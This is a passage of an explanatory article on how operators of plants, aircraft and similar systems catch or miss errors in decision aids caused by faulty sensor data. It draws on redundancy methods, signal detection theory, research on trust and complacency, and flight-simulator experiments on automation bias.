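# How operators understand and detect errors in decision aids fed by faulty sensor data

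## How sensor data become advice, and how they go wrong

A decision aid is a system that turns data into a warning, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Pilots, plant operators, air traffic controllers and clinicians all use such aids, and much of the data comes from sensors such as pressure gauges, thermometers, flow meters, satellite receivers and electrodes on a patient's chest. The operator is the person who monitors the aid and either acts on its output or overrides it. If a sensor fails, or something goes wrong between the sensor and the screen, the aid may keep producing advice that looks ordinary, and the operator may be the last check on it.

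Engineers, psychologists and accident investigators have all studied how operators catch or miss errors caused by faulty sensor data. Psychology matters a good deal, but an operator can only notice a fault that leaves some trace, and the trace depends on what broke and what other data the operator can compare the reading with.

### From the sensor to the screen

*Virtual sensors validate vital data*, a Control Global article for control engineers, opens with a hazardous waste tank that was filling up. The truck that would empty it was not due until after a long weekend, and nobody wanted to cut production unnecessarily, so the staff had to know the tank's true level.

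The instrument on such a tank in effect weighs the liquid, because it measures pressure rather than height. Inside it, a sensing element converts the pressure into an electrical signal, a conditioning circuit processes the signal, an interface stores it and passes it on, and a power supply runs the other parts. The assurance company DNV lists these four parts for sensor systems in general. A computer then typically polls the instruments in turn and labels each value with the time and the tank. Software filters the values because raw readings jitter. For example, circulating the liquid through a heat exchanger can put a constant ripple on a tank's level. Averaging removes the ripple but adds some delay.

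The software then uses the density of the liquid to convert the pressure into height, and the flow into the tank, or the recent rise in level, to estimate when the tank will be full. This last step is a very simple model, and it produces the advice to carry on until Monday or to cut production now.

These steps make up the data pipeline, and some information is lost along the way. The advice on the screen may not show how old the pressure reading was, whether the filter threw out some values, or where the density came from. Clarke, an engineer at Oxford, proposed a "self-validating" sensor that runs diagnostics on itself and sends an uncertainty with each measurement. He also described a demonstration system built around a flow meter. The uncertainty helps an operator only if every later step passes it on.

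### What can go wrong with a reading

In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in a sensor's output when nothing is wrong with the system it measures. That condition matters because an unusual reading may be accurate if something unusual has happened. They also note that engineers have no agreed classification of these faults. The first six rows below follow their scheme; the last three cover cases in which the sensor may be working properly.

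| Fault | What reaches the screen when the true value is X | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (bias) | X plus a constant | Normal; it rises and falls with the process |
| Drift | X plus an error that changes with time | Normal at first |
| Scaling | X times a wrong factor | Normal; the error is larger at high values |
| Noise | Random values | Erratic, unless a filter smooths it |
| Frozen value | A constant | Normal whenever the true value should be steady |
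| Loss of signal | Zero, or nothing at all | Usually obvious |
| Delay | The value X had some time ago | Normal until something changes quickly |
| Wrong label | The true value of something else | Normal |
| Spoofing | A value that an attacker has chosen | Normal, by intention |

Sensor faults often have ordinary physical causes. A thermocouple (a temperature sensor made of two joined metals) reads too cool when it partly detaches from the surface it measures. A resistance thermometer kept at high temperature for long periods can drift by several degrees a year. A loose lead makes the signal come and go. Balaban and colleagues rate such intermittent faults as the hardest to track.

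*A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy* (Domajnko, 2024) reports from the literature that short and open circuits are mostly easy to detect, a constant offset is difficult, and drift is hard to notice at first. *Fault detection in level and flow rate sensors* (Fellini, Vesipa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a water system in an Italian alpine valley, where an 80-kilometre main connects 20 municipal networks, and gave its sensors one fault at a time. In one version of the drift fault, a level gauge gained an error of 20% of full scale over ten days. On a six-metre gauge, the error would reach 1.2 metres but grow by only five millimetres an hour, and a healthy gauge of this type can be off by nine millimetres. Nobody would notice such slow drift at first, because the water level itself rises and falls all day.

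The harm depended on the direction of the error as well as its size. When the gauge in a municipal tank stuck at zero, the control system overfilled the tank, which wasted water and pumping energy, but the town kept its supply. When the gauge stuck at full scale, the system stopped filling the tank and it quickly ran dry. Upward drift had the same effect more slowly. (The control system in this simulation acted on the readings by itself, with no operator in between.)

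Frozen values are hard to detect because a healthy sensor also shows a nearly flat line when the quantity it measures is steady. Healthy readings usually jitter a little, so a perfectly flat trace can suggest a stuck sensor, but a filter may have removed the jitter from every trace on the screen. A stuck sensor can also produce noise around its constant value, so its trace may jitter too.

Lost signals are easier to detect. Fellini and colleagues left them out of their detailed results partly because a control system detects missing data without any special algorithm. But if the software fills the gap with the last good value, the operator sees a frozen reading instead of missing data. Scarl, in *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data*, a Boeing paper on automated diagnosis for space systems, warns that a diagnostic program may reach wrong conclusions if it uses obsolete data instead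 of treating the data as missing.

How easily people notice a fault also depends on the kind of instrument. A simple switch has only two states, so a defective one can look the same as a working one that has detected nothing. Rezabek (2015), in *Make sure you can trust your diagnostic measuring tools*, prefers a continuous reading where the budget allows, because people can see it fall or go flat.

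Wrong labels and spoofing leave no sign of error on the operator's display. As examples of wrong labels, Scarl mentions a thermometer with the wrong fluid passing over it and a radar tracking the wrong object, though both instruments may be measuring accurately. In spoofing, someone feeds a receiver false signals that it accepts as real. For example, a satellite navigation unit may compute a smooth and plausible position from a counterfeit broadcast. To detect either kind of error, the operator needs a cross-check, meaning a comparison with a source that does not depend on the same sensor.

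### Sensor, pipeline or rule

An error in the sensor, the data pipeline or the aid's own rules can produce the same wrong advice, but each gives the operator different clues.

If the pressure instrument on the waste tank has an offset, its reading is wrong on every display, including any beside the tank, and disagrees with independent instruments. If the instrument is sound but the polling computer has stalled, the display beside the tank shows a different number from the one in the control room. Several unrelated readings may also have frozen at the same minute, which would be unlikely if the sensors were at fault.

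An error can also lie in the model rather than the sensor. For example, if an aid calculates a liquid's depth from pressure using a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre when the real density is 1,100, it will show a true depth of 4.0 metres as 4.4. Testing the sensor will not reveal the error, because the pressure reading is correct. To find it, someone has to know that the calculation depends on density or measure the depth directly.

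An operator can hardly tell these cases apart from the advice alone, because a rule turns a bad reading into a firm conclusion. Scarl gives a typical diagnostic rule: if sensor A reads zero, B reads between 100 and 150, C is above 10 and D is on, there is an 80% chance that component E is broken and a 20% chance that F is. The rule depends on all four sensors working. If one is faulty, the conclusion is wrong, but the rule still reports 80%. *Impacts of Sensor Degradation on Measurement Uncertainty in Prognostics and Maintenance Decision-making*, by Thai, Do and colleagues, describes a similar effect in maintenance, where degraded sensors make fault detection and estimates of a machine's remaining life less precise.

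Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that an automatic controller can camouflage a developing failure by continually correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the situation is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

### Voting among duplicate sensors

The usual defence against a bad sensor is to install more than one. If two gauges on the same tank disagree, one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. With three, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably the faulty one. For four identical sensors P, Q, R and S, Scarl gives the rule that if P equals Q, Q equals R, and P does not equal S, then S is faulty. In practice "equals" means "agrees within a tolerance", and widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

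Many plants use a two-out-of-three arrangement, in which a protective shutdown requires agreement between two of three transmitters. Engineers can add an alarm that sounds when one transmitter's reading deviates from the other two. Rezabek warns that if somebody silences this alarm and nobody writes a work order, the plant keeps running with a degraded system.

Voting also assumes that sensors fail independently. Fellini and colleagues observe that sensors of the same age tend to have similar lifetimes, so sensors installed together often fail together. A shared power supply, ice, or a technician who calibrates all three gauges against the same wrong reference could also cause simultaneous errors. In such a common-cause fault, two false readings can outvote a true one, or all three can agree on a wrong value. An operator would reasonably find agreement among the gauges reassuring, but in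 these cases it is misleading.

### Checking one quantity against another

One way around this is analytical redundancy, which uses known relations between different quantities to test whether a reading can be true. In *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, Ray, Geiger and colleagues (1983) tried it on a 5-megawatt research reactor at MIT. The reactor had four measurements of power and four of coolant flow, but only two of the temperature difference between the coolant leaving the core and the coolant returning to it. Comparing those two could reveal a fault but not which measurement was wrong.

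The team calculated a third value for the temperature difference from the reactor's power and flow. At a flow of 143 kilograms of water a second, each megawatt that the coolant carries away corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 °C. The full model also allowed for heat losses and for the time water takes to travel round the loop. One of the power sensors sat in the outlet pipe and responded late, so the team varied its tolerance according to how fast the coolant temperature was changing.

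If one temperature sensor agrees with the value computed by the model and the other does not, the second sensor is faulty. If the two sensors agree with each other but not with the computed value, both sensors may have failed in the same way, a component of the plant may have failed, or the model may have received wrong information. Voting between the sensors would have shown no problem. Comparing their readings with the computed value reveals the conflict, but finding the cause takes further information.

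A water tank shows the same logic on a scale that anyone can follow. Its floor area is 2 square metres. Water enters at 0.30 cubic metres a minute and leaves at 0.20, so the level should rise at

(0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.05 metres a minute.

The level sensor shows 1.50 metres. Ten minutes later it should show 2.00, and it still shows 1.50.

Something is wrong, but this relation combines three measurements, and an error in any of them could produce the same mismatch. The level sensor may have frozen, the inflow meter may be reading high, with only 0.20 cubic metres a minute coming in, or the outflow meter may be reading low, with 0.30 going out. A leak of 0.10 cubic metres a minute would also produce this mismatch, even if all three instruments were right. *Distinguishing Sensor and System Faults by Utilizing Minimum Sensor Redundancy* (2017) counts a leaking tank among "system faults", changes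 in the plant that make its normal equation invalid.

A pressure gauge at the bottom can show whether the level is rising. Water 1.50 metres deep presses on the floor with about 14.7 kilopascals, and water 2.00 metres deep with about 19.6. If the gauge reading has risen from 14.7 to 19.6, the water is half a metre deeper, which is consistent with the flow meters, and the level sensor is wrong. If the reading has stayed at 14.7, the level sensor is right, and the operator should suspect the flow meters or a leak and will need another measurement to tell which.

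This reasoning assumes that only one thing has failed and that the pressure gauge is independent. If both gauges report through the same interface card and the card stalls, both readings freeze, and their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. Fellini and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing two level gauges with a third value, calculated from the flows in and out. They decided against a Kalman filter, a standard technique that keeps correcting a prediction with fresh measurements, because a bad gauge would have distorted the value used to check it. Without those corrections, the uncertainty of the calculated level grew at every step, and they had to reset its tolerance periodically.

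The check also works only when the level should be changing. If inflow and outflow are equal, a frozen sensor's reading would match the flow balance indefinitely, whereas a rise of 0.05 metres a minute exceeds the gauges' nine-millimetre error in about eleven seconds. The balance must also include every route by which liquid enters or leaves the tank. Control Global describes how Jim Coleman, an engineer at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States, used the same relation in reverse to calculate a flow from the change in a tank's level, a method with the same requirement. Some displays draw such relations on the screen, so the operator does not have to do the calculation.

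### Why designers leave some faults to people

Designers do not automate every check, partly because of cost, even though a computer does these sums faster than a person and without the lapses that boredom causes. Balaban and colleagues also cite weight, space, electrical power and complexity, and Ray and colleagues mention places too radioactive for extra instruments. Fellini and colleagues note that in a system with two sensors and no model, the only way to find the bad sensor is to send a technician.

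The number of cases is another obstacle. Scarl calculates that a conventional program would need 48 rules to keep diagnosing four identical sensors as they fail one after another. He reports that serious attempts to handle complex systems with unlike sensors failed because there were too many cases. His remedy was to have the program simulate the whole system and treat a sensor like any other suspect part, which reduces the 48 rules to four short descriptions. But he assumes that the model accurately describes how the system should behave, so the method would fail if, for example, a pipe were missing from the model.

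Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation itself. An automatic alarm can watch the process, but she asks who notices when the alarm system is not working. She also doubts that the public would accept high-risk systems with no human in them, so people would keep some of this work even if engineers could automate all of it. She draws on industrial practice and earlier studies, and does not measure how often operators fail. Her argument is still consistent with how these systems work, because a fault that reaches the operator without a warning has already passed any automatic checks and is therefore likely to look normal.

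### Terms for what operators do

Psychologists have names for the errors operators can make when an aid fails, and the tank illustrates two of them. If the level sensor freezes at 1.50 metres while the tank fills, the high-level alarm stays silent. An operator who misses the overflow because the aid did not report it has made an *omission error*. If the sensor drops to zero instead, the aid may recommend opening the inlet further. An operator who does so while the pressure gauge shows a nearly full tank has made a *commission error*, which means following wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

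*Automation bias* can cause either mistake. It is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, as when the operator reads "open inlet" and never looks at the pressure gauge. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Checking once per shift would be complacent for a tank that can overflow in twenty minutes, but may be enough for one that rarely goes wrong and does no harm when it does.

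*Trust* is an attitude about how far a system can be depended on. It does not always match behaviour, since an operator may distrust a level sensor but keep using it because there is no other. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides people's use of automation when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. They use "reliance" broadly, to mean any dependence on automation. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, such as closing the inlet at a high-level warning. *Reliance*, in this narrower sense, is not acting while the alarm is silent, such as leaving the inlet open without checking the level. A frozen sensor that keeps the alarm silent causes harm through reliance, because the operator takes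 the silence to mean that no action is needed.

A *mental model* is an operator's working understanding of what a system measures, how it reaches its output and how it fails. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) reviews the term's long and untidy history across several fields. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), an accurate mental model allows an operator to understand and predict the system's behaviour. Rezabek gives an example of an inaccurate one. When asked about the oil in an old Toyota, his son said that the low-pressure light was not on. Rezabek pulled the dipstick and found the engine more than two quarts low. The light responds to oil pressure, but his son thought it measured the amount of oil.

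## What theory says an operator needs in order to notice bad data

Most comparisons an operator can make are less conclusive than checking an engine's oil level with a dipstick, because even healthy instruments disagree a little. When two readings differ, the operator has to judge whether the difference is ordinary variation or a fault. Signal detection theory describes this judgement. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar.

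### Hits, misses and false alarms

Here the "signal" is bad data. Judging bad data to be bad is a hit, accepting them is a miss, and rejecting good data is a false alarm. How often each happens depends partly on *sensitivity*, meaning how well the evidence separates bad data from good, and on the *threshold*, meaning how much evidence the operator wants before calling the data bad.

In the water tank example, suppose the operator compares the level gauge with a level calculated from the pressure at the bottom. When both instruments are working properly, the difference between them follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. If the level gauge consistently reads 25 millimetres too high, the whole curve moves up by 25 millimetres. An operator who queries every difference above 16.5 millimetres will catch 80% of the bad readings and query 5% of the good ones.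 With a threshold of 8.5 millimetres, the operator will catch 95% of the bad readings but query 20% of the good ones.

Sensitivity is the same in both cases, since the two curves are still 2.5 standard deviations apart. The operator needs better evidence to catch more faults without more false alarms. For example, averaging four independent comparisons would halve the scatter and double the sensitivity, but would add some delay.

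The best threshold depends on the base rate *p*, which is the proportion of cases in which the data are bad, and on the costs of the two mistakes. It is easiest to state as a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing this evidence if the data are bad, divided by its probability if they are good. The operator keeps the expected cost lowest by calling the data bad whenever

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

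The formula follows from comparing two risks. The risk of rejecting the data is the loss from a false alarm times the probability that the data are good, and the risk of accepting them is the loss from a miss times the probability that they are bad. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the data are bad equal the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). The threshold is the point where the two risks are equal.

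If 1% of readings are bad and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9.9 to justify a query. On the tank, a difference of about 22 millimetres is enough. If 10% of readings are bad, the required ratio drops to 0.9 and a difference of about 12 millimetres is enough. So an operator who hears that frost has damaged some of the gauges should query differences that it was sensible to ignore the day before.

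### How often a flag is right

Many operators see only a warning flag. Suppose a cross-check flags 80% of the advice based on bad data and 5% of the advice based on good data. The results for 10,000 pieces of advice are as follows.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with bad data | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bad cases that the check flags | 80 | 800 |
| Cases with good data | 9,900 | 9,000 |
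| Good cases that the check flags | 495 | 450 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 80/575 = 14% | 800/1,250 = 64% |
| Chance that unflagged advice rests on bad data | 20/9,425 = 0.2% | 200/8,750 = 2.3% |

The check is equally good in both columns. At the lower base rate, about six flags in seven are false, but an operator who has noticed this may still be wrong to ignore them. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, so at a base rate of 1% it is worth acting on if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm (99/16). A false alarm does very little harm when acting on it only means glancing at another gauge.

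A bare flag also hides the size of the difference. With the threshold at 16.5 millimetres, differences of 17 and 30 millimetres produce the same flag. But if the base rate is 1% and the only possible fault is the 25-millimetre offset, the chance that the data are bad is about 3% at 17 millimetres and 45% at 30. An operator who can see the size of the difference can therefore judge much better whether the data are bad than one who sees only the flag.

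### Why a second look at the same sensor adds nothing

Suppose the first check flags the data and the operator makes a second check of the same quality. If the two checks err independently, a second flag multiplies the odds that the data are bad by 16 again, which raises the probability from 14% to 72%.

Now suppose the second check is another display of the same level sensor. It shows the same number whether the sensor is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 14%. Likewise, if an aid recommends opening the inlet because this sensor reads low, a low reading on the level display adds no evidence that the level is low. A second display can reveal only faults between the sensor and the screen.

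Comparing two instruments is less effective when their errors are partly dependent. If half of all bad cases have a common cause that pushes both instruments the same way, a check that would have caught 80% of bad cases catches 40%. If 1% of cases are bad, the share of its flags that are correct falls from 14% to about 7%. To use a cross-check well, an operator therefore has to know what the two sources share, and numeric displays seldom show that.

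### What trust rests on

During a shift, operators often go by their trust in an aid rather than working through Bayes' rule. According to Lee and See, people's beliefs about an aid shape their trust in it, and that trust influences whether they intend to rely on it. Workload, time pressure and confidence in their own ability also affect what they then do.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. With the tank, an operator might know that the overflow warning has been right for two years (performance), that it calculates the level from pressure and an assumed density (process), and that the designers meant it for fresh water (purpose).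 If someone fills the tank with brine, process and purpose both give the operator a reason to doubt the calculated level before any warning has been wrong, but the two-year record does not.

They also describe how trust can fail to match what the automation can do. *Calibration* is the overall match between trust and capability. It is poor when an operator overtrusts a poor aid or distrusts a good one. *Resolution* is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent aid only slightly more than a mediocre one. *Specificity* can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, the operator trusts each part or mode according to its own capability. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

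Temporal specificity matters most for an aid whose reliability depends on its inputs. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time with good data and 20% of the time with bad data, and 1% of its data are bad. It is then right 98% of the time overall. An operator who expects that rate is well calibrated on average but badly overtrusts the aid whenever a sensor fails. After the cross-check described earlier raises a flag, the operator should expect the aid to be right 88% of the time, which is a reason to look further but hardly a reason to discard the aid.

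A long record is therefore weak evidence about today's reading, and the operator needs current information about the inputs. Trust also tends to lag behind events, and sensors can fail and recover faster than trust adjusts. Lee and See describe an analysis in which a fault affected trust most strongly at first and the effect then faded. The resulting equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation.

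Functional specificity can mislead too. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. That is sensible when the controllers are independent, but if two aids use the same pressure sensor, a failure in one should reduce trust in both. An operator who doesn't know about the shared sensor has no reason to trust the other aid less.

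Their review also reports that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant error, probably because people can learn to work around a constant error. An intermittent fault should therefore make an operator suspicious sooner than a steady offset of the same size, if its effects are visible. According to the review, people also monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust may keep growing while they miss occasional faults.

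Computerization can also remove independent evidence about the plant. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound, and who felt uneasy away from "these sights and smells". They use the quotation to show that trust has an emotional side, but the colour of the fire also gave the operator a check that did not depend on the plant's sensors.

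The theory is more useful for identifying what information an operator needs than for measuring whether the operator trusts the aid the right amount. Measuring calibration means comparing the operator's trust with the aid's capability, and a trust rating of seven out of ten has no obvious equivalent in percentage points of reliability.

### Attention and competing tasks

Good evidence only helps an operator who looks at it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They proposed that attention plays a central part in both, and found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

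On this account, an operator who is busy running a pump by hand checks the automated tank less often. The operator doesn't read the pressure gauge, which can lead to either an omission error or a commission error.

Several kinds of evidence support the account. Lee and See cite a study in which people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed more when the automation was highly reliable. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe eye-tracking research in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. They also cite two attempts to fix this by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Both failed, which suggests that people can have a display in view without attending to it. Bainbridge gives an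 example from process plants, where managers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, built a computer model from simple connected units. It reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the operator. A simple mechanism could therefore produce the pattern without laziness or bad character, though people may work differently.

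Competing tasks don't fully explain why operators miss failures. Bainbridge cites vigilance research to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where very little happens effectively for more than about half an hour. Those people may have no other task. The study in which people who only had to monitor caught almost every failure seems to conflict with this, but an experiment may contain more failures in an hour than a plant has in a year.

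### How little checking counts as complacency

The word "complacent" also blames the operator, and Moray and Inagaki objected to it in 2000. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. A missed fault is weak evidence of complacency, because an operator with many instruments to watch can divide their time perfectly and still be looking elsewhere when one fails. On this view, researchers have shown complacency only if the operator checked less often than the optimal rate.

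That rate can be surprisingly low. Suppose it takes one minute to check the pressure gauge, the level sensor freezes once in 10,000 hours on average, and the tank overflows 20 minutes after it freezes. An operator who checks every 20 minutes will catch every freeze in time, but will spend three minutes an hour checking, or 500 hours for each freeze caught. If an overflow does less damage than 500 hours of the operator's time is worth, the best policy is never to check. Checking once an hour would not be worthwhile either, because it takes a third of the time and catches a third of the freezes.

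An operator who followed this policy would miss every frozen sensor, and an experimenter who counted misses would record total complacency. If the tank held something that would poison a river, the same behaviour would be far below the optimal rate, even in a year when no sensor froze.

One reply is to measure checking directly. Merritt and colleagues agree that inferring complacency only from an error is somewhat circular, and they define it by the attention people give to monitoring. This removes the circularity but does not establish how often people should check. In their online survey, 475 people said how often they would check the automation in imaginary scenarios, and the researchers counted less checking as more complacency. People's attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers (the correlation was −0.42), but some of those who said they would check least may have been making a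 reasonable choice.

Attitudes are a poor guide to performance. Lee and See cite an experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to a proper test. It calculates an optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applies the calculation to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the attention account would predict. But they became more efficient over time, and the paper concludes that complacency did not explain their poor monitoring. The calculated optimum depends heavily on the costs the modellers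 chose. In their model the best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, whereas in the tank example rarer faults justify less checking.

The reply therefore succeeds only in part. There is good evidence that people move their attention away from reliable automation, but much less evidence that they move it too far. According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey themselves accept that the shift may be rational when an aid is very reliable. If operators check less than they should, better displays or fewer competing tasks may help. If they already check at the best rate and still miss dangerous faults, telling them to be more careful will not help much, and the plant needs an automatic comparison or a slower process.

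### Losing the practice that checking needs

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation gradually takes away operators' knowledge of what a plausible reading looks like. Operators learn how a process responds by controlling it by hand, because every action produces feedback. If they only watch, they get little of that practice, yet they are expected to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

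She describes several losses, the first of which is physical skill. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Losing this skill makes faults harder to detect as well as to correct, because an operator who takes over and sees the level swinging cannot easily tell whether an instrument is wrong or the last valve movement was clumsy. In signal detection theory, the operator's own errors add noise and reduce sensitivity.

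Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute, because people understand little of it and remember even less without practical exercises. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Operators also need a current picture of the plant, including what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just opened an inlet expects the level to rise, and will find a flat trace odd. Because this expectation doesn't depend on the level sensor, the operator can use it to check the sensor without extra work. An operator who has to take over suddenly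 has no such expectation to compare with the reading.

If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person, even a skilled operator cannot check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concludes that the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Advice based on faulty sensor data may well look acceptable. She adds that if operators must follow the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

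*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), a retrospective by a former US accident investigator, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that supports part of Bainbridge's case. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. But the experiment compared controlling with monitoring, so it provides little evidence about skills that decay over years. Lee and See describe a study with the same limitation, in which ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's later detection of automation failures. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit more likely came from renewed attention or a more up-to-date understanding of the system.

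Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work.

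Operators get even less practice at noticing faults when sensors are reliable. If a level sensor freezes once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,700 hours a year will encounter the fault about once every six years. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

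## Laboratory experiments in which the aid gives wrong advice

Researchers have little to measure when an operator encounters a frozen sensor only once in six years, so psychologists create failures in the laboratory. In the usual design, an aid works well for a while and then gives wrong advice or none. Correct readings stay on the display or one click away, so participants can catch the error if they check these readings and believe them.

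### A simulated engine fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports an early case from a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) describes the same flights in more detail, based on video recordings. Twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline took part. Four used a paper checklist and eight used electronic checklists on touch screens. For many items, the electronic checklists sensed whether the crew had completed them.

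Just after take-off from San Francisco, the simulated aircraft hit birds. A fire warning lit up and sounded for nine seconds, then stopped, and nothing else suggested a fire. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse and produced very little thrust. A crew that shut down the left engine would have to rely on the right one.

One of the four crews with paper checklists shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight with electronic checklists. All twelve landed safely. The crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues concluded that an electronic checklist can discourage crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on the state it displays rather than on the system itself. They thought that working through a procedure from memory could also discourage crews from gathering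 information.

The evidence for this is thin. Segal points out that nobody tested these results with rigorous statistics. If the type of checklist made no difference and six of the twelve crews were going to err anyway, the crews with paper checklists would still do at least this well by chance about 27% of the time. An expert who sat in the cockpit also gave the crews with the more automated checklist the highest marks for communication and decision making. Every crew had a checklist and the same fire warning, so the study cannot show how crews would have done without an aid.

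### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. The details below come from Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty students each flew a simple flight simulation for about 67 minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

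Half of the participants had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six, so it was right 88% of the time. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These misses are omission errors. Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but the average implies 59%. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nine of the 39 aided students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. The unaided group never received these instructions, so it offers no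 comparison for commission errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, although the aided students did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated as the difference between the other two.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
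|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and removed about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would help on balance until it failed on about one event in five. This calculation assumes that every mistake does equal harm, so the average score would be the wrong measure if missing one of the unannounced events meant losing the aircraft.

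The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so the belief may have come from their behaviour.

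Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions.

People could follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked but gave them too little weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka wrote a scenario based on the engine fire, in which a computer and the gauges pointed to different engines. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference. Skitka took this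 as evidence that the students in the flight task had not looked at the gauges.

In the flight task, the wrong instructions generally told people to act when the gauges implied doing nothing, so people may have followed them simply because they preferred to act. The written scenario also addressed this possibility by having both sources recommend an action, and no bias towards the computer appeared. However, the students answering it had time to weigh the evidence because they were not flying. The result shows that people can compare the two sources sensibly when they are shown both, but it is only indirect evidence about what they looked at while flying.

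### Recording what people check

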